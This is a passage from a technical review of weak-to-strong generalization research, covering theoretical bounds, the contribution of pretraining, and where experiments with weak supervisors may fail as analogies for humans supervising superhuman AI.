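OpenAI's experiments mostly used yes/no questions and cross-entropy, which the original theorem does not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared distance and KL divergence and obeys a version of Pythagoras's theorem. For classification, the bound becomes

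student's cross-entropy ≤ teacher's cross-entropy − KL(student, teacher) + a small error

Both cross-entropies are measured against the ground truth. The student has to minimize the KL divergence with its own prediction as the first argument, which is the reverse direction that Yao and colleagues also recommend.

Convexity is harder to satisfy here, because the average of two logistic classifiers is usually not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore make the student a weighted mixture of k classifiers that share the same frozen features. The extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. They used 100 classifiers in their experiments.

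On four text datasets, every larger GPT-2 student had lower loss than its GPT-2 teacher, and loss fell and misfit grew as student size increased. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, whereas under the theorem the gain should be at least as large as the misfit. The main reason again seems to be realizability, since even students trained on correct labels had substantial loss. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured error against the best strong model's predictions instead of the correct answers, gain and misfit matched much better. This supports their explanation, but error measured this way shows how closely the student resembles the best strong model, not whether it is right.

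The bound also concerns loss, while OpenAI computed PGR from accuracy. The theorem does not guarantee that a student with lower loss is more accurate, though the two usually improve together. Suppose a teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51 on three yes/no questions and 0.01 on a fourth. It gets three out of four right, with an average cross-entropy of 1.66. A student that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.49 every time has a lower average cross-entropy, 0.71, but gets all four wrong.

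Xu and colleagues removed the assumptions of convexity and realizability by averaging over all the teachers that random training might produce. Their bound adds a residual term to the right-hand side. This term disappears when the student's answers equal the average answers of all the teachers that could have led to that student.

This can help even in the worst case of the two-question test, where the truth is (0,4). Suppose training is equally likely to produce a teacher at (3,4) or at (3,−4). Both lead to the student (3,0), which is their average. The teachers' errors are 9 and 73, which average 41, and the student's error is 25, so the average gain is 16, equal to the misfit. The guarantee covers only the average, so a developer who happened to get the first teacher would still end up with a student worse than that teacher.

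This works only because the teachers' errors cancel. If training always produced the teacher at (3,4), the residual would be 40 and the bound on the student's error would be 9 − 16 + 40 = 33. The bound would hold, since the student's error is 25, but it would not help when the teacher's error is 9. Xu and colleagues proved that the residual vanishes as the student becomes much wider than the teacher, in a simple regression model where the teachers' weights are assumed to scatter randomly around a mean.

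### Mistakes with correctly labeled neighbors

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead studied where the teacher's mistakes are. (This is Hunter Lang of MIT, not the Lang of the debate experiments.) Their main example is a crude teacher that labels a movie review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

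This rule mislabels a complaint about "an incredible burden" but gets the same sentence right when it says "a horrible burden" instead. A student that recognizes the two as paraphrases and gives them the same label cannot match the rule on both. If it fits the many correct labels around the mistake, it will correct the mistake as well. The researchers call this pseudolabel correction, a pseudolabel being a label that comes from a model or rule. They call a second effect coverage expansion, in which the student does well on reviews that the teacher never labeled.

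The theorem needs enough of these connections between right and wrong labels. Take reviews that share the same true class, and let G be those the teacher labeled correctly and B those it labeled incorrectly. For any set U of reviews in G, let N(U) be all their neighbors, which in this example are paraphrases. The expansion condition is

P(N(U) | B) > c · P(U | G) whenever P(U | G) > q

For any large enough set U of the correctly labeled reviews (G), the share of the incorrectly labeled reviews (B) that are neighbors of U must be more than c times U's share of G. If c is 0.5 and U is 90% of G, its neighbors must include more than 45% of B. The condition only has to hold for sets of reviews that some possible student would answer correctly and consistently.

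Expansion helps because it forces some of the student's disagreements with the teacher to be corrections. Suppose the teacher mislabels 20 of 100 reviews and the student disagrees with 20 of the labels. If 15 of the disagreements are corrections and 5 are new mistakes, the student has 10 errors: the 5 new ones and the 5 it failed to correct. With two possible answers, this arithmetic always gives

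student's error = d + α(1 − 2x)

where d is the share of labels the student disagrees with, α is the share of labels that are wrong, and x is the share of wrong labels it corrects. In the example, 0.20 + 0.20 × (1 − 1.5) = 0.10.

Nobody can observe x without the correct answers, but expansion guarantees that it is not too small. Lang and colleagues derive the limit

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c) + a penalty for inconsistent answers

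The penalty grows with the share of reviews on which the student's answer changes between neighbors. The theorem also requires that α be below one half and that the student not disagree with the teacher too often. Without the penalty, the theorem guarantees that the student beats the teacher when d is less than 1.5cα.

Disagreement with the teacher appears to help the student in the misfit bound and hurt it here because the theorems rest on different assumptions. Under Charikar and colleagues' conditions, every disagreement moves the student toward the truth. In classification, a disagreement can be a correction or a new mistake, so for a given number of corrections, fewer disagreements mean fewer new mistakes.

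Coverage expansion follows from similar reasoning. If a student answers consistently and misjudges an unlabeled negative review, it will also misjudge a paraphrase of that review that contains "horrible". The teacher labeled the paraphrase correctly, so the student's answer disagrees with the label. A student that fits the labels well therefore cannot make too many mistakes on unlabeled reviews that have correctly labeled paraphrases.

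Earlier theories of this kind required a student whose answer almost never changed between neighbors. Lang and colleagues also proved a version for students that answer most reviews the same way they answer most of those reviews' neighbors, as long as expansion does not depend on a few rare connections. Ordinary training is more likely to produce such a student.

### A check on movie reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb, a public set of movie reviews. The two-word rule labeled only 6% of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier using SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into numerical features. GPT-4 and a paraphrasing model supplied the neighbors. The table gives the student's worst results from five training runs.

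| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the teacher (α) | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the labels (d) | 12% | 29% |
| Calculated limit on error, labeled reviews | 5% | 37% |
| Actual error, labeled reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Calculated limit on error, unlabeled reviews | 37% | 33% |
| Actual error, unlabeled reviews | 16% | 29% |

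For negative reviews, the calculated limit was below the teacher's error rate, and the student did correct the labels. For positive reviews, the limit was above it, and the student's worst run was slightly less accurate than the teacher. The student averaged 69.1% accuracy over the five runs, against the teacher's 67.1%, but the runs varied too much to show a reliable improvement.

Overall, the student reached 81.8% on the test reviews, compared with 89.4% for the same classifier trained on correct labels. A second student, given only a list of the words in each review, scored 50.1%. It reproduced the rule exactly on labeled reviews and gave all the unlabeled ones the same answer. Both students trained on the same labels, so the difference came from their features, and a list of words doesn't show that two differently worded reviews mean the same thing.

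The calculated limits are estimates rather than proven bounds. Finding the set with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so the researchers retrained the student five times and used the lowest expansion they saw. They also left out the penalty for inconsistent answers. The experiment covered only two classes from one dataset, so it was a limited test of the theory.

The direction of expansion also matters. An earlier theorem about self-training (training a model on its own predictions) depends on how many correctly labeled neighbors the wrongly labeled examples have. For positive reviews, it would need an expansion above 0.49 in that direction, but Lang and colleagues measured 0.32. Their own theorem measures expansion starting from the correctly labeled reviews and works with any value above zero, although a low value may not guarantee an improvement.

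### Systematic errors and missing ground truth

Neither theorem guarantees a gain when the teacher makes mistakes that the student can easily learn. In the two-question test, a teacher at (5,0) has an error of 25, the same as the teacher at (3,4). But (5,0) is on the student's axis, so the student copies it exactly, and both the misfit and the gain are zero. This matches OpenAI's side experiment, in which students barely outperformed supervisors whose errors they could reproduce.

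In the expansion theory, a systematic error is one that covers a whole neighborhood. If a teacher misreads every version of a sarcastic review, the student has no correctly labeled paraphrase to learn from. When c is 0, the limit is d + α, which is never below the teacher's error rate. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite inherited systematic mistakes as one reason weakly supervised students still do worse than students trained on correct labels.

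Checking whether the conditions hold requires the correct labels that weak supervision is supposed to replace. Lang and colleagues could not have measured α or c without them. They used correct labels to separate the teacher's right labels from its wrong ones, and a classifier trained on correct labels to make sure that each paraphrase kept its true class.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that unlabeled data cannot fill this gap in general. For squared error, when the student is a projection onto a linear space of possible answers, they give an exact formula:

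gain = the part of the teacher's error that the student cannot represent − the error of the best possible student

In the two-question test, suppose the teacher is at (3,4) and the student at (3,0). The gain is 16 if the truth is (0,0) and −16 if it is (0,4), and the two models' answers are the same in both cases. Li and Cai construct a less extreme pair in which the same supervisor has a gain of −1 or 3. Without correct labels, any procedure for guessing the sign must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, however much unlabeled data it has. If an experimenter knows that the student can represent the truth, the misfit gives the gain exactly.

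A limited number of correct labels can also determine the sign. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 were enough to keep the error rate at 10% when every decision depended on the same unknown quantity. When the decisions were independent, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 decisions to 749 for 256. These figures depend on the noise and the size of the gain, and all of Li and Cai's experiments used synthetic data. Their guarantees exclude ordinary finetuning of a whole network, which does not behave like a projection.

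### Prediction or explanation

The misfit bound implies a lower bound on PGR. If the student can represent the truth exactly, the strong ceiling has no error, so PGR measured in squared error is at least the misfit divided by the teacher's error. In the two-question test, this lower bound is 16/25, or 64%. But computing it requires a trained student and the correct answers, and an experimenter who has both could measure PGR directly.

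The expansion theorem has the same limitation, because estimating α and c requires correct labels and d comes from the trained student. The theorem also bounds the student's error but not the ceiling model's, which is needed to calculate PGR. Both theorems are therefore better for explaining a result than for predicting it.

Theorists can predict the size of the gain for much simpler models. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. For one class of target functions, and under an assumption about the statistics of the random features, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Reducing the teacher's error tenfold would then reduce the student's about a hundredfold. For other target functions and stopping times, the improvement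 can be smaller or disappear.

No such formula exists for GPT-4. OpenAI could not have used either theorem to predict, from the models and datasets alone, that PGR would be much higher on language tasks than on reward modeling. The misfit results also assume that most of the student is frozen, whereas OpenAI finetuned whole networks. A network that size could in principle fit every weak label, which would reduce the misfit on those examples to zero, so the theorem does not explain why the pretrained students did not fit them all.

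## What pretraining contributes to the gain

OpenAI's researchers suspected that the students failed to fit every weak label because the labels mainly elicited what pretraining had already taught them. There is fairly good evidence for one reading of this, that language models owe their gains mostly to pretraining. Another reading, that no student can gain without pretraining, is false as a general rule.

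### Reading answers from the student's activations

The OpenAI team used linear probes to see what their student models represented. A linear probe is a simple classifier, here logistic regression, that predicts the answer from a model's internal activations while the model's weights stay fixed. If the probe does well, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the answer. The team probed the last layer before the output and averaged the results over a subset of the language tasks.

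A probe trained on the base model with correct labels scored 72%, while finetuning the whole model on correct labels scored 82%. When the team first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe scored 78%, closing 60% of the gap. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the naively finetuned student's own answers, so the student's activations separated right from wrong answers better than its outputs did.

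The probe needs correct labels, so it can be used to examine a student but not to train one. It also can't fully separate eliciting what the student already knows from teaching it something new, because most weak labels are right and the student could learn from them. Running the same experiment on a large model with no pretraining would be a useful control, but the team did not report one.

The prompting results are harder to explain as teaching. On seven language tasks, the team put five examples with weak labels in the student's prompt instead of finetuning it. Smaller students did poorly, but the largest did about as well as with naive finetuning, or better. Finetuning with the confidence loss still beat both. Five examples, some of them mislabeled, can do little more than show the student which task to perform. The largest models may have done well because they had seen similar questions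 in pretraining, a concern known as pretraining leakage.

### Pretraining as a warm start

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, varied the pretraining itself, first in a mathematical model and then in real language models. (Wei Yao also led the earlier work on reverse KL.)

Their mathematical model represents a task as a direction. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the correct answer is f(v\*·x), where v\* is a fixed direction and f is a curve. Statisticians call this a single-index model because the answer depends only on the input's position along one direction. The supervisor and the student have the same form, each with its own direction in place of v\*. The student learns the task by turning its direction toward v\*, and the supervisor's direction is partly aligned with v\*.

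Yao and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA) on unlabeled inputs as a stand-in for pretraining. The inputs vary equally in every direction except one, along which they vary more, and PCA can find that direction. If it is close to v\*, the student is nearly right before it sees any labels, except that PCA cannot determine which end of the direction is positive. The student learns that from the weak labels, and if the PCA direction and v\* coincide, it needs nothing else from its supervisor.

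Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, whose correlation with v\* is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. Yao and colleagues assume that f has no overall linear or quadratic trend, as with z³ − 3z, so a student almost at right angles to the truth gets hardly any signal about which way to turn. Adapting an earlier theorem, they show that if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, such a student makes no real progress even on correct labels, so the strong ceiling does worse than the weak supervisor. Pretraining is necessary here because the student has too little data to learn the task from scratch.

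With enough pretraining, the student starts inside a region around v\* where training pulls it mostly toward the truth. Measuring error as the squared distance between the student's direction and v\*, Yao and colleagues prove that

student's error ≤ r × (error at the region's edge) + (1 − r) × (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. The weight r starts at 1 and shrinks with every training step, so the limit moves from the first error to the second. In the second, 7δG/μ is the noise that comes from training in steps of size δ. The other part comes from the supervisor: φ limits how far its labels distort the direction of training, and μ measures how firmly correct labels would pull the student back. The student's guaranteed error therefore falls at first and then levels off at a floor that depends on the supervisor's bias.

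As a simplified picture, suppose the truth is due north on a compass, the supervisor points 40° east of it, and pretraining leaves the student 20° west. Training on weak labels turns the student eastward, through north, and eventually toward the supervisor's 40°. In simulations of 2,000 training steps, students whose starting correlation with the truth was at least 0.7 quickly beat their supervisor, leveled off, and then drifted slowly back toward the supervisor's error. A student that started at 0.1 never beat its supervisor.

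The theorem gives less support than the simulations do to the idea that a student can beat its supervisor. A student that matches its supervisor exactly has nothing left to learn from the weak labels, and by the paper's inequality this can happen inside the region only within φ/μ of the truth. Any supervisor inside the region therefore has a squared error of at most φ²/μ², which is no more than half the student's guaranteed floor. This means the theorem can guarantee an improvement only over a supervisor outside the region. The region it can guarantee is also small. For three example curves, it extended between 0.6° and 6.1° from the truth, while simulations suggested about 50°.

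### Students taken from different stages of pretraining

For the language-model experiments, Yao and colleagues used two model families whose developers had published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. They trained students from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, with one-billion-parameter models from the same families as supervisors. They used two public preference datasets, CAI-Harmless for harmlessness and HH-RLHF for helpfulness. For each dataset, the supervisor labeled 4,000 examples, the student trained on them once, and the researchers tested it on another 4,000. They averaged results over five random seeds.

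Students from the earliest checkpoints did worse than their supervisors. At later checkpoints, student accuracy rose above the supervisor's and then leveled off, with fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next. The pattern was similar in both families and on both datasets, and Yao and colleagues describe it as a phase transition.

The change came early in pretraining. The paper gives the first 15 Pythia checkpoints as an example of the failing stage, and Pythia's developers saved these within the first 4,000 of 143,000 training steps, less than 3% of the total. Much of the later pretraining apparently did little for these students. This fits the theorem, in which the supervisor sets a floor, but preference data may simply have offered little more to gain.

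A more basic difficulty is that a large model isn't strong at the start of pretraining. It may know less about the task than the small supervisor, and would then do badly even when trained on correct labels. Yao and colleagues did train ceiling models, but their plots of accuracy during pretraining show only the student and the supervisor. Without the ceiling's accuracy at each checkpoint, readers can't tell whether pretraining raised the share of the gap that students recovered or just made them better at the task.

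The researchers also compared two predictors of student accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints. One was the accuracy of linear probes trained on correct labels, and the other was evaluation loss, a standard measure of pretraining progress. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that each predictor accounts for, and the absolute value of the rank correlation.

| Student and dataset | R², linear probe | R², evaluation loss | Rank correlation, linear probe | Rank correlation, evaluation loss |
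|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

By either measure, the probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases, but the exception was a different case for each measure. The clearest result is Pythia on harmlessness. Yao and colleagues suggest that developers could use probes to predict whether weak supervision will work, though the probes would need correct labels.

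The experiment's design may also account for part of the correlation. According to the paper's main text, the student's backbone was frozen and a linear layer on top made the predictions. If so, the probe and the student were both linear classifiers on the same model's activations, one trained on correct labels and the other on weak ones, and one would expect their accuracies to rise together.

### A gain without any pretraining

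*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student can beat its teacher without any pretraining. Both models are the same random two-layer networks that Oliveira and Paquette later studied. The student's only advantage is that it is much wider than the teacher, and the gain comes from stopping its training early.

Gradient descent learns some patterns faster than others. If the student picks up the true pattern quickly and the teacher's mistakes slowly, it can stop after learning most of the first and little of the second. A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose the truth is a single pattern, scaled so that a model that always answers 0 has a squared error of 1, and the teacher's error is 0.1. Because the teacher is the best fit its few neurons allow, its error splits in a fixed way:

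- *Understatement:* the teacher reproduces the true pattern at only 90% of its strength, which contributes 0.1² = 0.01.
- *Spurious patterns:* the teacher adds patterns that are not part of the truth, which contribute the other 0.09.

Now suppose the student learns the true pattern at a rate of 1 and the spurious ones at a rate of 0.01. After 5 units of training time, it has learned more than 99% of what the teacher shows of the true pattern and about 5% of the spurious ones. Its error is about 0.011, roughly a ninth of the teacher's. After 500 units, it has learned nearly all of the spurious patterns too, and its error rises to 0.099, almost the same as the teacher's.

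Stopping early removes the spurious patterns but cannot correct the understatement, because a student that starts from zero is trained only on a weakened version of the true pattern. Its lowest possible error here is 0.01, the square of the teacher's error. Medvedev and colleagues prove a slightly looser limit for their networks in general, which is that the student's error is at least three-quarters of the square of the teacher's. The quadratic improvement that Oliveira and Paquette found is therefore about as large as these networks allow. On tasks that mix several patterns, a student may improve less than this because different patterns need different stopping times.

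PGR can still be high under this limit. If the ceiling model makes no errors, PGR measured in squared error can be at most 1 minus three-quarters of the teacher's error. The maximum is 92.5% for a teacher with an error of 0.1 and 55% for one with an error of 0.6. The limit is tightest for poor teachers, which matter most if the aim is to supervise models far beyond human ability.

Medvedev and colleagues note that a student finetuned from a pretrained starting point can escape the limit. In the example, such a student could begin with the part of the true pattern that its teacher leaves out. A student can therefore gain without pretraining, but pretraining can provide what early stopping, however well timed, could not extract from the labels.

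Yao and colleagues reply in an appendix that results like this one show what is statistically possible under particular assumptions. They argue that real language tasks are so complex that a randomly initialized model often gets stuck, so in practice pretraining makes the effect reliable. That position is reasonable but narrower than the paper's abstract, which calls pretraining "the essential prerequisite" for weak-to-strong generalization. The proof supporting that claim also depends on a special case in which the task has no linear or quadratic trend and there are too few examples to learn it from scratch.

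Little evidence from real data could settle whether the gain requires pretraining. The CIFAR-100 students of Guo and colleagues may have gained without it, but they are not a clear counterexample because there are doubts about how their labels were made.

### Which features the student needs

Other theorists treat pretraining as the source of the student's features, the internal quantities from which it computes an answer, and ask which features let a student trained on weak labels outperform its supervisor. The misfit and expansion theorems also depend on good features, but they assume the student already has them.

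Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, studied an extreme case in which the weak supervisor is hardly better than chance. Both models are linear classifiers with more features than training examples, and both fit their training labels exactly. The student could represent the supervisor's rule perfectly, but it can still succeed because its features vary more strongly along the direction that determines the correct answer. Fitting the labels with the smallest possible weights favors such directions, so the faint signal in the labels accumulates there while the effect of the errors is spread thinly over many other features, which statisticians call benign overfitting.

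The theory's main assumption is that pretraining has already made the right direction stand out among features that follow a Gaussian distribution. It predicts that, under the right conditions, a student will go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy as weakly labeled examples are added, even if the labels don't become more accurate. In some of these conditions, a student trained on the smaller set of correct labels used to train the supervisor would still be guessing. An experimenter could test this by keeping one poor supervisor and varying only how many examples it labels.

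In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) explain gains on tasks that are easy enough for both models, where the supervisor's errors come mainly from noise in the limited set of correct labels it trained on. In their example, the supervisor identifies a car's make from its overall design, which takes many features to describe, while the student uses the logo, which takes few. The supervisor's mistakes about design have little to do with logos, so they act as random noise in the student's training and average out over many examples.

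Let d_w and d_s be the number of independent features that the supervisor and student use, and let k measure how far the two sets overlap. If the supervisor trains on n correct labels and then labels N examples for the student, the errors due to noise are proportional to

supervisor: d_w / n

student: k / n + (d_s / N) × (d_w − k) / n

The student inherits the supervisor's noise where their features overlap and averages out most of the rest. For example, a supervisor with 100 features and 1,000 correct labels has a noise value of 0.1. A student with 20 features and 10,000 weak labels has a noise value of about 0.020 if all its features overlap with the supervisor's and 0.005 if only a quarter do. Pretraining helps because stronger pretrained models tend to need fewer features for a given task.

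This account predicts that students should gain more from supervisors whose features differ from their own. As support, Dong and colleagues cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which found that weak-to-strong performance was lower when the two models were more similar. That study compared the models' answers rather than their features, so it supports the prediction only indirectly. The account also relies on noisy training labels, so it does little to explain results on chess puzzles, where each position has one best move and the supervisor's mistakes come mostly from playing badly.

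In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) assume that pretraining has narrowed the search for the right feature to a small set of directions, and they prove that training on weak labels can find the right one among them. The task is reward modeling, with a reward that sums contributions from several separate abilities. The student writes its own training examples, almost all of them relevant to the ability in question, and the weak model scores them. The number of examples needed then grows roughly as s to the power 1.5, where s is the size of the small set, and does not depend on the full number of input dimensions.

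In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a set of 128, the student's relevant neurons that started with enough of the signal reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right feature within 10,000 steps. Neurons for a second, related ability kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own feature. With standard finetuning on correct labels, the student had not finished learning the target feature after 20 million steps and was already forgetting the second ability, whose neurons had reached about 0.8 alignment with the wrong feature.

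This comparison favors the weak labels for reasons unrelated to their weakness. Only the weakly supervised student could concentrate on relevant inputs, while the standard student trained on inputs from every direction. The theorem also doesn't show that the student surpasses its supervisor at the target ability, because the supervisor's errors limit the guaranteed accuracy. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it keeps other abilities that the specialized supervisor never had, whereas the usual definition requires a student to beat its supervisor on the task itself.

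Generative finetuning, OpenAI's best method for reward modeling, trains the student on relevant text before it sees any weak labels. Awano and Suzuki expect this to help with the target task by concentrating the student on relevant inputs, but they think it may weaken related abilities. OpenAI reported results only for the target task, so testing this prediction would require repeating the experiment and measuring the student's other abilities too.

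Somerstep and colleagues are more pessimistic about naive finetuning. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, they model a pretrained student as a mixture of concepts, or ways of responding, that it learned from its training text. The student can infer the target concept from the weak supervisor's examples and apply it using its own greater knowledge, as long as some blend of its existing concepts gives the right behavior. Naive finetuning instead tends to teach the student the supervisor's systematic errors. Wu and Sahai respond that their own theorem gives conditions in which naive finetuning succeeds.

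One alternative is refinement, in which the strong model rewrites the weak labels before training on them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, a 2025 follow-up by Somerstep and colleagues, examines this method. Yao and colleagues summarize its result as showing that a model that lacks the necessary concepts cannot select the right one from biased labels. Refinement can make better use of the concepts a model learned in pretraining, but it can't supply missing ones.

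The most direct test of whether supervisors only elicit what a student already knows would be to pretrain two otherwise identical students, one of them on text with a single concept removed, and give both the same weak labels. If supervisors only elicit, only the student that saw the concept should beat its supervisor on tasks that need it. Experiments on the Pythia and OLMo checkpoints come closest to this test, but an early checkpoint lacks nearly everything, so its failure can't show which missing knowledge mattered.

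## Where the analogy to humans supervising superhuman AI breaks down

Burns and colleagues warned in the original paper that two differences could each make their results too optimistic. The first is pretraining leakage. If weak labels mainly elicit what the student already learned in pretraining, the experiment is not informative about superhuman models that acquire their abilities differently. The second is imitation saliency, the possibility that future models will copy human mistakes more readily than today's students copy the mistakes of small models. Later researchers found further differences between the experiment and human supervision of superhuman AI.

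### Students that can predict people

A model pretrained on a vast amount of human writing is probably good at guessing what a person would say about almost anything. If developers then train it on human labels, some of them wrong, the rule "answer as the rater would" fits every label, while "answer correctly" fits only most of them. A student that learns the first rule will be no better than its raters. OpenAI's students were supervised by small language models, which they had not been pretrained to predict, so imitation was probably harder for them.

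A result obtained with a small model as supervisor may not hold for a person of the same accuracy, because how much a student improves can depend on which errors its supervisor makes. In the original experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but the students' gain over their supervisors almost vanished when Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into the question. They also made several sets of labels that contained as many errors as a real supervisor's, but in different places. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students picked them up much faster than a real supervisor's. PGR varied widely across the sets, even though all were equally accurate.

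Later work has added little direct evidence. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) measured how often students of different sizes agreed with their supervisor. Without any additional method, agreement stayed between 0.90 and 0.87 at every size. This is at most a weak form of the trend OpenAI reported, and it doesn't show how well a student would imitate people.

Abram Demski, who researches alignment theory, pointed out in a November 2025 post, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, that the laboratory setting may be changing because pretraining data can include text written by earlier AI models. If GPT-4 had been pretrained on a large amount of text from the same finetuned GPT-2 that later supervised it, it could easily have learned to mimic that model. An experimenter could test this by adding the supervisor's writing to the student's pretraining data and checking whether the gain shrinks. This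 would bring the experiment closer to the case of humans supervising a model pretrained on a great deal of human text.

### Abilities that nobody demonstrated

The pretraining data of GPT-4, the strong student, very likely contained questions like those in SciQ, along with their answers, a problem called pretraining leakage. But nobody will have written down the answers to questions that only a superhuman model can solve. Such a model might learn to solve them through reinforcement learning, for example. Burns and colleagues expect abilities learned without human examples to be harder to elicit.

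As a partial answer, the researchers ran an experiment with images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, and the students were two DINO models, which had learned to represent images without category labels. AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet. Using those labels, they trained a linear classifier on each DINO model's frozen features and tested it on another 10,000 photographs.

AlexNet, the supervisor, scored 56.6%. The student built on the weaker DINO model reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. The student built on the stronger DINO model reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 42%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the test with the stronger DINO model. Averaged over ten runs, the supervisor scored 54.9% and the student 66.8%, against a ceiling of 74.5%, for a PGR of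 about 61%. The effect is therefore repeatable. The students also can't have seen the labels during pretraining.

However, humans can still guide a model that is trained without labels. *Position* (2026), a paper on visual learning, discusses how human supervision enters supposedly unsupervised models through their data and training objectives. DINO learned from ImageNet photographs, which people had collected category by category. People can also recognize the categories, such as breeds of dog. The test therefore shows that weak labels can elicit an ability the student never saw demonstrated, but that ability was not superhuman.

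Demski argues that the usual explanation for the effect implies a limit. If weak labels steer a student toward the most similar behavior in its pretraining data, the student should perform at most about as well as the best examples there, which in many fields come from top human experts. To do better, it would have to rely on something else, such as the general tendencies of its architecture. Demski thinks this is possible, since chatbots can usefully answer questions that nobody has asked before, but warns that these tendencies may be alien to human ways of thinking.

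The DINO result counts against the narrowest version of this argument, because those students had no examples of the task to draw on. The checkpoint experiments by Yao and colleagues do not help settle it, since they varied how long a student had pretrained, not whether the data contained the answers. Board games would allow a better test, because a chess program can become superhuman by playing against itself and other programs can grade its moves.

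### Supervisors that share the student's mistakes

A supervisor can correct a student only where the two disagree, so what each of them gets wrong may matter as much as how often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, tested this on OpenAI's language tasks. Before any weak-to-strong training, the researchers measured how similar the supervisor's answers were to the student's:

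similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that each get 80% of yes/no questions right would agree on 68% of them, because both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually agree on 84%, they are 16 points above chance out of a possible 32, so their similarity is 0.5. The measure used in the study also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

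The more similar the two models were, the less the student gained from training (a correlation of −0.85). But much of this relationship reflects differences in accuracy, because a student that starts out far less accurate than its supervisor is less similar to it and also has more room to improve. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation. It was still statistically significant, but Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish causation. That would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

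The researchers also question whether supervisors only elicit what the student already knows. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time, which the researchers attribute to elicitation. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge gained from the supervisor. Some of that 42.2% may be chance, since a second ceiling model trained with a different random seed would also get some of those questions right. Training one would show how much the supervisor contributed.

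Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If weak-to-strong training works better because the supervisor and student make different mistakes, it may become less useful when AI models act as supervisors. The analogy to human supervision, though, depends on how far human mistakes overlap with those of a strong student.

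Recent comparisons suggest that people and language models overlap considerably in ordinary reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that the two gave closely aligned answers to everyday reasoning problems, and that changing a single word could make both more or less accurate. Participants' accuracy was moderately consistent when they saw the same problems again (r = 0.60), so the human errors were not just lapses of attention. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared 651 human errors with 2,138 errors by language models. Both made similar kinds of errors, though order effects were weaker and less consistent in the models.

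These studies compare people with general-purpose language models, which are closer to the student in OpenAI's experiment than to its weak supervisor, so they don't show that a small finetuned model is a good substitute for a person. If future student models also make humanlike mistakes, the correlation found by Goel and colleagues would predict smaller gains from human supervision. People may also make quite different errors on work they cannot understand than on everyday problems.

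The obvious way to check the analogy is to use human supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggested having third-graders label the data for OpenAI's strongest models, to see whether the results resembled those with small models as supervisors. No such experiment appears to have been published. An experiment with human supervisors would not be hard to run on questions with known answers, and it would test imitation saliency more directly than any experiment with two language models.

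### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiment, the supervisor labels the same kind of data it trained on, but a person supervising a superhuman system will often have to judge work unlike anything they have seen. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who is used to one type of scan and misreads images from a different machine.

To imitate this, they trained supervisors on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had them label photographs altered in one of 19 ways. The student was trained and tested on the altered photographs, so only the supervisor had learned from unaltered ones. For 11 of the 19 alterations, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

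The researchers then used three datasets in which the change occurs naturally. The table shows accuracy in percent for AlexNet as supervisor and the stronger DINO model as student, with the unshifted ImageNet test for comparison.

| Dataset | What is new to the supervisor | Weak supervisor | Naive student | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 |
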